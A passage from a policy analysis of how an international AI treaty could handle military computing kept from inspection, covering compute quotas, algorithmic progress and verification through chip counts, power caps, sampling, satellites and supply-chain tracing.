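The European and Californian thresholds only trigger duties such as reporting and risk management, so exceeding them would not make a military system illegal. Under the proposed ban at 10^24, however, a state with 10,000 excluded chips could carry out about 125 prohibited training runs a year.

To make a single prohibited run take a full year, the quota would have to be about 80 chips, which would have cost roughly $2.5 million in 2025. That figure rests on favourable assumptions. Under the less favourable assumptions Scher and colleagues use, the same chips would be 2.5 times as productive, so the quota would have to be 32 chips.

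A drafter could also copy the chemical treaty's limit on reaction vessels and cap the size of each cluster. A quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents could be split into 625 clusters of 16, with only slow links between them. The army could still run many models at once but would find it harder to train a large one. The cap might not work for long, because developers may learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume. Inspectors would then have to treat the 625 clusters as one.

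### Chips do not run out

Testing uses up chemical agent, so inspectors have new batches to check, but a chip can work for several years. Over five years, a state could use 10,000 H100-equivalents to perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest known training run used, without buying more chips or exceeding its quota.

The quota can therefore delay a prohibited run, making it take one year or four, but it cannot prevent the run if the state can wait.

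A trained model also remains usable after the computing that produced it ends. An army can copy the file, which it can't do with a kilogram of nerve agent, and run the copies on any suitable hardware, including machines that inspectors visit. Taking the excluded chips away afterwards would therefore not undo the breach.

### Better algorithms make a quota worth more

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g each year, then

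effective quota after t years = Q × g^t.

This is the number of chips that the same work would have required at the start. At g = 3, a quota of 10,000 chips would be equivalent to 30,000 after one year, 90,000 after two and 270,000 after three, without the state adding any chips.

Researchers disagree widely about g. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, studied the price of running models of a given quality and, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, estimated that the gain from algorithms was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, notes that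 these two estimates nearly match a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

That agreement may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from the same month, concludes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. But it also notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Gundlach's response to the review, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay the same, which appears to be the most recent measurement.

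| Yearly gain (g) | Source | What a quota of 10,000 is worth after three years | Quota that would keep the effect constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 41,000 | 2,400 |
| 2.8 | Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 226,000 | 440 |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 270,000 | 370 |
| 10 | High figure in Epoch AI's review | 10 million | 10 |

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. The estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. If that rate held for three years, 10,000 chips could do what would have taken more than two billion at the start, over a hundred times the number of AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nobody should set a treaty limit from this projection, but the estimate is still relevant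 because a state with a small secret programme would probably be trying to match existing capabilities.

Gundlach's figure of 1.6 is probably too low for a quota because it leaves out better training data. Epoch AI's review identifies better data as possibly the main source of progress, and an army could use it on excluded chips just as a company could. A figure of about 3 is a reasonable working assumption. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains depended on scale, and that larger training runs benefited more. A state with a few hundred chips might therefore gain much less than the average.

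The effect can be large even when a quota looks safe. Suppose an agreement aimed to prevent systems that took 10^27 FLOP to train when it was signed. A state with 10,000 chips would need eight years to train one. If g were 3, the same system would take 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP two years after signing. The state could wait until then and train it in under eleven months.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs, which should slow this erosion. But the excluded chips would also be a good place to hide such research.

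### How much computing armed forces want

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Between 12 and 16 million of these were running, depending on how long data centres took to install them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If sales for the whole of 2026 grew at that rate, the total sold would reach about 53 million by the end of the year.

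These figures are uncertain because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Most of Epoch AI's individual estimates have ranges that span about a factor of two. The database covers only the largest designers of AI chips and does not subtract retired chips.

No comparable count exists for armed forces. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns most chips to large technology companies and a significant minority to "Other". Its category for Chinese companies does not show how many chips the Chinese government owns or uses, and it leaves out smuggled chips.

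The best public evidence for the United States is its budget requests. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion for advanced chips for the spy agencies, subject to approval by Congress, and moved another $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. The agencies lacked the chips to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon separately asked for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in the 2027 financial year. The money would pay for chips and for hardened data centres accredited for highly classified work. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a request for computing that the government would own. These requests may overlap, so they should not be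 added together.

If half of the $29.5 billion went on chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, it would buy roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be several times lower, because secure buildings are expensive and Congress may not provide all the money. It could also be higher, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that government surveillance, military-adjacent work and industrial systems in China together account for 45,000 H100-equivalents. This is one writer's guess, and the writer describes this group of uses as the hardest to estimate.

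| | H100-equivalents | Date | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million | End of 2025 | Estimate from company data |
| AI chips running worldwide | 12 to 16 million | End of 2025 | Depends on installation time |
| OpenAI's use | 1.7 million | End of 2025 | 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Largest known data centre | 1.5 million | November 2026 | Estimate |
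| US "AI Arsenal" request | Perhaps 480,000 | 2027 financial year | Rough conversion from dollars |
| Chinese surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI | 45,000 | 2026 | One writer's guess |

The chemical negotiators could set a limit in the wide gap between what laboratories use and the larger amount an army would need for a campaign. With compute, the military use to be allowed seems to require far more than the training run to be prevented. The American military seems to want hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, while 80 could complete, within a year, a training run large enough to fall under the proposed ban. Even if the estimate of American demand were ten times too high, that demand would still be 600 times what the banned run needs.

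Armed forces do not need to exclude all their computers from inspection. Inspectors could visit those that handle military pay, spare parts and weather forecasts. But even if the Pentagon excluded only one per cent of 480,000 chips, those 4,800 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

A quota is easier to fit into a looser agreement. If states wanted to prevent only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, an allowance of 10,000 chips would leave a wide margin at first, though better algorithms would reduce that margin every year. The allowance would still be small compared with the American requests.

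### The same quota for everyone, or shares by size

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same one-tonne limit for Luxembourg and the United States. An equal compute quota for every country would be simple to state and hard to call unfair. It would also suit an agreement to prevent dangerous AI, because 10,000 chips can train the same model in any country.

One drawback of equal quotas is their combined size. At 10,000 H100-equivalents each, 193 states could exclude 1.93 million, more than the capacity of the world's largest known data centre. Most states would not need their full allowance, and some might offer it to an ally. NATO's 32 members could exclude 320,000 between them, compared with 10,000 for a country without allies. Clause 6 would forbid states from pooling their quotas, but other countries would find it very hard to check whether an American analyst was using a computer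 in Norway.

Shares proportional to each state's AI compute would match demand better. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Dividing the same 1.93 million in those proportions would give the United States 1.39 million and China 193,000. China would have little reason to accept a seventh of its main rival's allowance. States would also have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the negotiations ended.

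Countries have tried unequal shares before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan demanded parity and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

A limit based on population or economic output would be harder to manipulate than one based on a count of chips, but any formula that gave large states as much compute as their armed forces wanted would also give them enough to build what the agreement prohibited. One low limit for every state is better for a strict agreement. In a looser agreement, a workable compromise might be equal quotas for the United States and China and smaller quotas for other states, though those states would resent it.

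### A fixed number or a moving one

A fixed number is easy to remember and leaves governments nothing to renegotiate. The one-tonne limit has stayed the same since 1997. But a fixed compute quota would allow more capable AI each year as algorithms improved.

Negotiators could instead reduce the quota at the rate at which algorithms improve:

quota after t years = Q ÷ g^t.

At g = 3, keeping the danger roughly constant would mean cutting an allowance of 10,000 to 3,333 after one year, 1,111 after two and 370 after three. Defence ministries would probably argue for a rising allowance instead. If world computing capacity kept tripling each year, a ministry that wanted to keep the same share of it would ask for 270,000 after three years, more than 700 times the reduced allowance.

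An automatic formula would also turn a scientific dispute into a military one. If the parties agreed to adjust the limit for better algorithms but not on how to measure the improvement, one could cite Gundlach and claim a limit of 2,400 chips after three years, while another could cite the high figure in Epoch AI's review and propose ten. The measurements depend heavily on information from companies that might be supplying the chips.

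Agreeing on a schedule of reductions in advance would avoid that argument. For example, a cut of 40 per cent a year would take a quota from 10,000 to 2,160 in three years. This is slightly faster than Gundlach's estimate requires and much slower than the others require. The parties could meet every year to decide whether to speed up the schedule. A reduction would be less painful than it sounds, because the state could keep using the surplus chips under inspection.

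The rules for changing the schedule matter as much as the schedule. If every party has to agree, the state that benefits most from the exemption can block a cut. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members that cannot reach consensus on tightening the controls on a listed chemical can do so by a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds all of them. Great powers would be less willing to accept such a vote on military equipment. It could help to have the quota fall automatically unless the parties agreed to stop it, because a deadlock would then make the limit stricter.

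Proposals for AI agreements already allow for some revision. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the training thresholds after the agreement took effect. A note to the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the treaty's limit as "likely still safe for some time yet" and leaves later changes to the treaty's procedures.

### Could a purpose clause work?

The phrase "protective purposes" is useful in the chemical treaty because outsiders can recognise protective equipment, and testing that equipment requires little chemical agent. The nearest equivalent for AI would be "defensive purposes", but computing for defence looks much like computing for attack.

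Cybersecurity is the clearest example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack versions that did not yet have them. It succeeded against six versions, for about $1,000 each. A military team could run the same test to find out how quickly its own computers needed updating or to break into someone else's, and the chips, the model and most of the results would be identical for both purposes.

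One machine can also serve many purposes. The US Naval Postgraduate School's new Nvidia supercomputer supports weather modelling, cybersecurity, ocean research and operations research (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). It could switch from forecasting a storm to planning an attack without any change visible to a visitor.

Armed forces are also likely to resist a narrow list. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". A purpose clause with that wording would rule out almost nothing, since each government decides what its own law allows.

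Narrower promises are possible. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of its models, and a contract it was completing with the National Security Agency in May 2026 was to rule out use on Americans' data. White House officials accepted this partly because the law already restricted the agency's work on Americans. The promise would not reassure a foreign government worried about the same model.

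A better clause would specify the permitted types of computation rather than the permitted military purposes. It could let armed forces run existing models on excluded chips for any lawful purpose, but forbid them to train new ones. This would restrict training, which the proposed agreements treat as the most dangerous activity, without requiring a ministry to disclose which intelligence or weapons work it was doing.

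The clause would need to distinguish carefully between running a model and training it. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job. An army would want to fine-tune models on classified reports, and the clause could allow this up to 10^22 FLOP per model. The limit would count all earlier fine-tuning of the same model so that nobody could divide a large run into small ones. The clause would also have to forbid using existing models to search for better training methods, because an army could do that without changing any parameters.

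Outsiders could not see whether a state was obeying such a clause on uninspected chips. But if a defector or a leaked document revealed a large training run on those chips, the state could not excuse it as defensive work. The single-facility rule for chemical agent has the same advantage when someone finds an undeclared laboratory.

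## Checking a national limit on excluded military compute

A state that keeps chips out of routine inspection mainly wants to hide what they compute, and may care less about hiding how many it has. A compute quota could therefore allow some checking if inspectors learned little beyond the number of chips. Letting them see more would make the arrangement more like the Chemical Weapons Convention's and less useful to armed forces.

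The OPCW's checks on Schedule 1 chemicals rest on six duties, and each has a rough equivalent for chips.

| Chemical duty | Equivalent for excluded chips | Does it survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One declared site | One data centre at an address the inspectorate knows | In principle, but armed forces have good reasons to refuse |
| Cap on the size of vessels | Cap on power supply and network links | Partly, because newer chips loosen a power cap |
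| Initial description | Floor plan, electrical and cooling equipment, list of servers | Yes |
| Yearly forecast and report | Planned deliveries, then chips received, removed and held | Yes, and the accounts are simpler |
| Facility agreement | Rules on escorts, covered screens and counting tools | Yes |
| Routine inspection | A count of chips without access to their work | Only if the state gives up part of the exclusion |

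The initial description would be more useful for compute than it is for chemicals. A chemical laboratory's equipment is separate from its stock, so the state describes its vessels once and reports its agent every year. In a data centre the equipment is the stock, so a list of servers, with the model and serial number of every chip, would show both what the site could do and how much of the quota it used. Later inspection teams could use the floor plan to notice a new room or an extra transformer.

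The yearly accounts would also be easier to balance:

closing stock = opening stock + chips received − chips destroyed or placed under inspection.

This equation has no entry for consumption, the figure that chemical inspectors find hardest to check. A chip that fails still exists, and the state can show it to inspectors. If a site begins the year with 9,000 H100s, destroys 500 in front of inspectors and receives 1,500, it should end with 10,000, and a lower count means chips are missing. Because chips may move between inspected and excluded stocks, the sending and receiving sites would both have to record each transfer by serial number.

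Inspectors could compare a forecast of deliveries with the manufacturer's records. A forecast of purposes, which the chemical treaty requires, would help them little, since the state would describe secret work as vaguely as it could. Yearly reports may also be too infrequent for chips, because a few lorries can deliver hundreds of servers in a day. The 90-day updates that Scher and colleagues propose would work better.

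A facility agreement would probably matter more at a military data centre than at a chemical laboratory. Before the first visit, the two sides could settle which screens and labels staff may cover, whether inspectors may bring any electronics, and who supplies the tools for reading serial numbers. A defence ministry that had agreed to these terms in writing would have fewer excuses for refusing inspectors entry.

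### One site is a target

If a state were allowed to keep excluded chips at only one declared address, an excluded cluster anywhere else would be a violation, whatever the state said about its purpose. Armed forces would object that the rule puts all their secret computing in one place and reveals its location to foreigners.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the strikes took the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. Six months later, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon had said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. An enemy does not have to hit the building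 itself, since a Washington think tank quoted in GDN Online's *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* listed power supplies and fibre-optic bottlenecks as further targets.

Secrecy is the weaker part of the objection, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is large enough that a major power would probably find it by satellite anyway. A confidential declaration would mostly confirm what the building was for. The danger of losing everything at once is harder to answer. Amazon lost data in only one of its three Emirati zones, but a military with a single site would have no other site to rely on.

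Negotiators could compromise, as the Convention's negotiators did when they let states make small amounts of agent at a second protective facility. A state might declare five sites with 2,000 chips each, so that one strike would destroy only a fifth of its capacity. But each site would then draw only about three megawatts and look much like an ordinary commercial building, which would make it hard for an enemy to find and make an undeclared sixth site just as hard for inspectors to find.

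Other ways of protecting computers would make inspection even harder. The United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) describes orbiting data centres as a way to keep critical national security work physically separate, and reports that China is developing a constellation of computing satellites with military and intelligence uses. Inspectors could count a satellite's chips before launch but could not recheck them in orbit.

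### Capping power and network links

A cap on a site's electricity supply is the nearest equivalent to the chemical treaty's limit on reaction vessels, because transformers and cooling equipment, like the vessels, are easy to see and take construction work to enlarge.

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates the size of data centres, gives a general factor of 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment and 1.2 for cooling and other losses at an efficient site. For 10,000 chips,

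10,000 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 14.6 megawatts.

About 12.2 megawatts of this goes to the computing equipment. A less efficient building, which uses 1.4 times as much power in total as its computing equipment because of cooling and losses, would need 17 megawatts. The cap would also have to cover backup generators, which the military would certainly want and could otherwise use to power extra chips.

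Like a national power limit, this cap would allow more computing as chips improved. The table applies the efficiency of two data centres, one in Nebraska and one in Inner Mongolia, to 12.2 megawatts of computing equipment. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Chips like those at | H100-equivalents per megawatt | H100-equivalents on 12.2 megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
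| Google Omaha, 2026 | 840 | 10,200 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 2,290 | 27,900 |
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 480 | 5,800 |
| Huawei Horinger, projected for 2028 | 400 | 4,900 |

A cap that allowed roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would allow nearly 28,000 by 2028 at a site like Google's. A military with chips like Google's could by then do almost six times as much computing under the cap as one with chips like Huawei's, and China would be unlikely to consider that an equal limit.

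Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Together these rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. A cap of 14.6 megawatts would then have to fall to about 5 megawatts after three years to allow the same amount of computing. The chemical negotiators did not face this problem, because the capacity of a 100-litre vessel does not change.

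A power cap would still be a useful backstop because it could stop the state from running 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site without visible building work. It could not show that the site had 10,000 rather than 20,000.

Limits on network links would restrict what the chips could do together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but they would severely slow a training run, in which groups of chips must keep exchanging large updates to the model.

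Suppose a link carries one megabyte per second. It can transmit more than 100,000 words each second, but exchanging the corrections to a large model during training would take much longer. If the model has 100 billion adjustable numbers and each correction takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes and would take 2.3 days. For a training run that needed a thousand exchanges, they would take more than six years.

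Developers can compress the corrections and exchange them less often, so the real limit would have to be tighter than this. Small groups of chips also matter under a strict agreement, since 128 H100s working alone at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about seven and a half months. Inspectors would have to go inside to follow the cables and check the links. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs physical access and monitoring, but not access to the code.

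### Three levels of access

How much inspectors could prove depends on how much access a state gives them. The state might let them count chips without seeing any workloads, let them watch only the perimeter and the power supply, or report a total that nobody checks.

| | Inspectors count chips | Inspectors see perimeter and power supply | State reports a total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips at the site | Established, within a small error | Loose upper limit on those running | Unproven |
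| Computing done in a year | Upper limit from the count | Upper limit from the energy used | Unproven |
| Whether the state trained a banned model | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Absence of chips elsewhere | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| What the state reveals | Chip models and layout | When the site is busy | The total itself |

Of these arrangements, only counting could confirm that a declared site was within its quota. Inspectors would see racks, serial numbers and cables. They would not learn whether the machines were translating intercepted messages or training a forbidden model, so the ministry would keep the secret it cares about most. The ministry would still worry that a visitor might plant a device, which is a reason for inspectors to use tools that both sides had examined and to leave them at the site. Future chips might report their own totals and reduce the need for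 visits, but a state could tamper with today's chips to falsify the reports.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring a site from outside. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. The method suited missiles because they need a very large vehicle. A server fits in a delivery van, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search nearly everything that went in or out, and a state that allowed this would have little reason to stop them from counting the servers inside.

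Inspectors would rely more on power meters at the perimeter. If a meter never showed more than 14.6 megawatts, they could calculate the most computing that any known chip could do with that much power. By 2028 this ceiling might be 28,000 H100-equivalents. That would rule out a giant training centre, but it would not show that the state had respected a quota of 10,000. The meter would also not detect spare chips that were switched off.

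Hourly meter readings could also show an enemy when an intelligence agency was unusually busy, even without revealing the computation itself. To limit this, the state could release only the highest reading and the total for the year. The total would also indicate how heavily a site's chips were used, which a chip count cannot show. A site that consumed half of its maximum energy probably did no more than about half of its maximum computing.

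An unchecked total resembles the reports that a state must make on naval reactor fuel, except that the IAEA can measure uranium before it goes to the navy, while nobody would have measured the chips. The report would prove nothing at first, but it might matter later if a budget document or a defector revealed that a state reporting 10,000 chips had 50,000. Other governments could then point to a false statement instead of arguing about what the quota covered. That prospect would do little to deter a government confident of keeping its secret.

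### Checking 45 servers out of 1,250

Inspectors who were allowed inside would not have to open every machine. At eight chips to a server, 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers. Suppose the state declares that all of them contain H100s, but 5 per cent, or about 62 servers, contain chips twice as fast. Inspectors pick 45 servers at random and examine the chips. The chance that they find at least one false declaration is approximately

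1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90.

If they found nothing and later checked another random 45, the chance of missing the deception both times would be about 1 per cent.

The chance of detection depends far more on the share of servers misdeclared than on the size of the site. With 12,500 servers and the same 5 per cent misdeclared, 45 checks would still have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one misdeclared server. If only 12 of the 1,250 servers were misdeclared, 45 checks would find one about 36 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need to open nearly 220 servers to reach 90 per cent. Missing them would be tolerable in this example, because 12 servers with double-speed chips would put the state only about 1 per cent over its quota.

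The arithmetic assumes that inspectors choose the servers after they arrive, that staff cannot swap machines in the meantime, and that inspectors can identify the chips. Identifying them could cause friction, because the surest method would be to run a short speed test, and a ministry would be reluctant to let foreigners run software on classified machines. Reading serial numbers is less intrusive, but they are easier to fake.

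Sampling also tests only whether the entries on the list are correct. A 1,251st server in a locked room is not on the list, so no sample drawn from the list will include it. To test whether the list is complete, inspectors would have to walk through every room and compare the site's power use with what the declared servers could draw.

### Finding undeclared data centres by satellite

A government that wanted to exceed its quota would do better to put the extra chips in a building inspectors don't visit. Syria kept bombs hidden through years of careful inspections elsewhere in the country, and a government could hide chips the same way.

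Outsiders have become quite good at finding large data centres whose owners are not hiding them. Epoch AI's public database began with 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79. Its researchers combine satellite images with building permits, news and company statements. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and they estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. About 80 per cent of these power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

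A secret military site would have no press release and probably no public permit, so researchers would depend much more on the images. How much the images show depends on the site's size. The table follows *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, and rounds power needs down to one megawatt per thousand H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Chance of detection if the state does not hide it |
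| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large complex with extensive cooling | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The limit of 10 megawatts is probably optimistic. It rests largely on one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs. It also states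 that images cannot show the chips inside. Epoch AI also warns that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Even a large site may be hard to identify, since Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

Deliberate concealment makes checking even harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to hide computers, such as building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water or placing them inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

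An agreement could forbid concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven such bans in past arms control treaties, along with ten promises not to interfere with other states' satellites and sensors, all in treaties between two countries. After the strikes on Amazon, the drafters would have to decide whether a bunker built to survive drones counted as concealment, since an army could truthfully say that it was protecting its computers from attack and not hiding them from inspectors.

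### Power use and heat

Electricity records provide a separate clue, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. A steady load of ten megawatts stands out to a utility, but smelters, chemical plants and large hospital campuses have similar loads. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have counted 137, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing to distinguish a small cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts from millions of businesses with refrigerators or telecoms equipment. A state can also generate power off the grid, or order its utilities not to share their records.

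Thermal images can help once inspectors suspect a particular building. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image released by the company SatVu that shows which of a site's substations and cooling units are running. Such an image could expose a supposed warehouse that gave off heat all night. But Scher and Thiergart caution that satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, so inspectors would usually have to visit to find out which it is.

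### Following the chips from the factory

Sales records are more promising than pictures, because even a well-hidden data centre has to get its chips from somewhere. Scher and colleagues expect that classified government programmes bought most of their chips through channels that investigators could trace. They suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of the sales records.

Public information is already enough to identify the owners of most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. That is a small share of the total but a hundred times a quota of 10,000 chips.

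Chip smuggling shows how large the gaps can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had discovered between 10 and 80 per cent of all the smuggling.

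Two of the clues came from comparing records, which an inspectorate could also do. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be five times a military quota of 10,000 chips. The gap does not prove that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* makes the other comparison, using customs figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The OPCW catches discrepancies in chemical transfers in much the same way, by asking both countries to report the transfers.

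For a whole country, inspectors could calculate

unexplained chips = chips acquired − chips under inspection − declared excluded chips − chips destroyed.

This would work well for a small country with a few thousand chips, but for the United States it would have to be accurate to better than one part in a thousand. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the country had roughly 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an error of one part in a thousand would be 14,400 H100-equivalents, more than the entire quota. A shortfall of that size could come from a secret data centre or from careless record-keeping at a few warehouses.

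The task would be easier for chips made after an agreement began. Almost all advanced AI chips depend on TSMC, on three companies that make fast memory, and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at those plants could register each chip before anyone bought it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden stocks could then no longer grow, and the main problem would be the chips that states already had when the agreement began. Because China is making more of its own chips, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

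### People who know

Hidden sites also need staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel and national intelligence. States could begin these with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around checks built into or attached to chips until the technology improves considerably.

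Whether people talk depends on how many know and how loyal they are. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, suppliers and a large power connection, so many people would know something about it. A thousand chips in an existing military building might need only a few dozen staff with security clearances, who would face prison for speaking to a foreign inspector. In Syria, the experts talked mainly after the government that employed them fell.

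How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If it bans runs of 10^24 FLOP or more, a state could complete one in a year with 80 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container, and inspectors would probably need an informant to find them. If the threshold is 10^27 FLOP, a state that wanted to finish a run in ten months would have to hide roughly 100,000 chips and a power supply of more than 100 megawatts.
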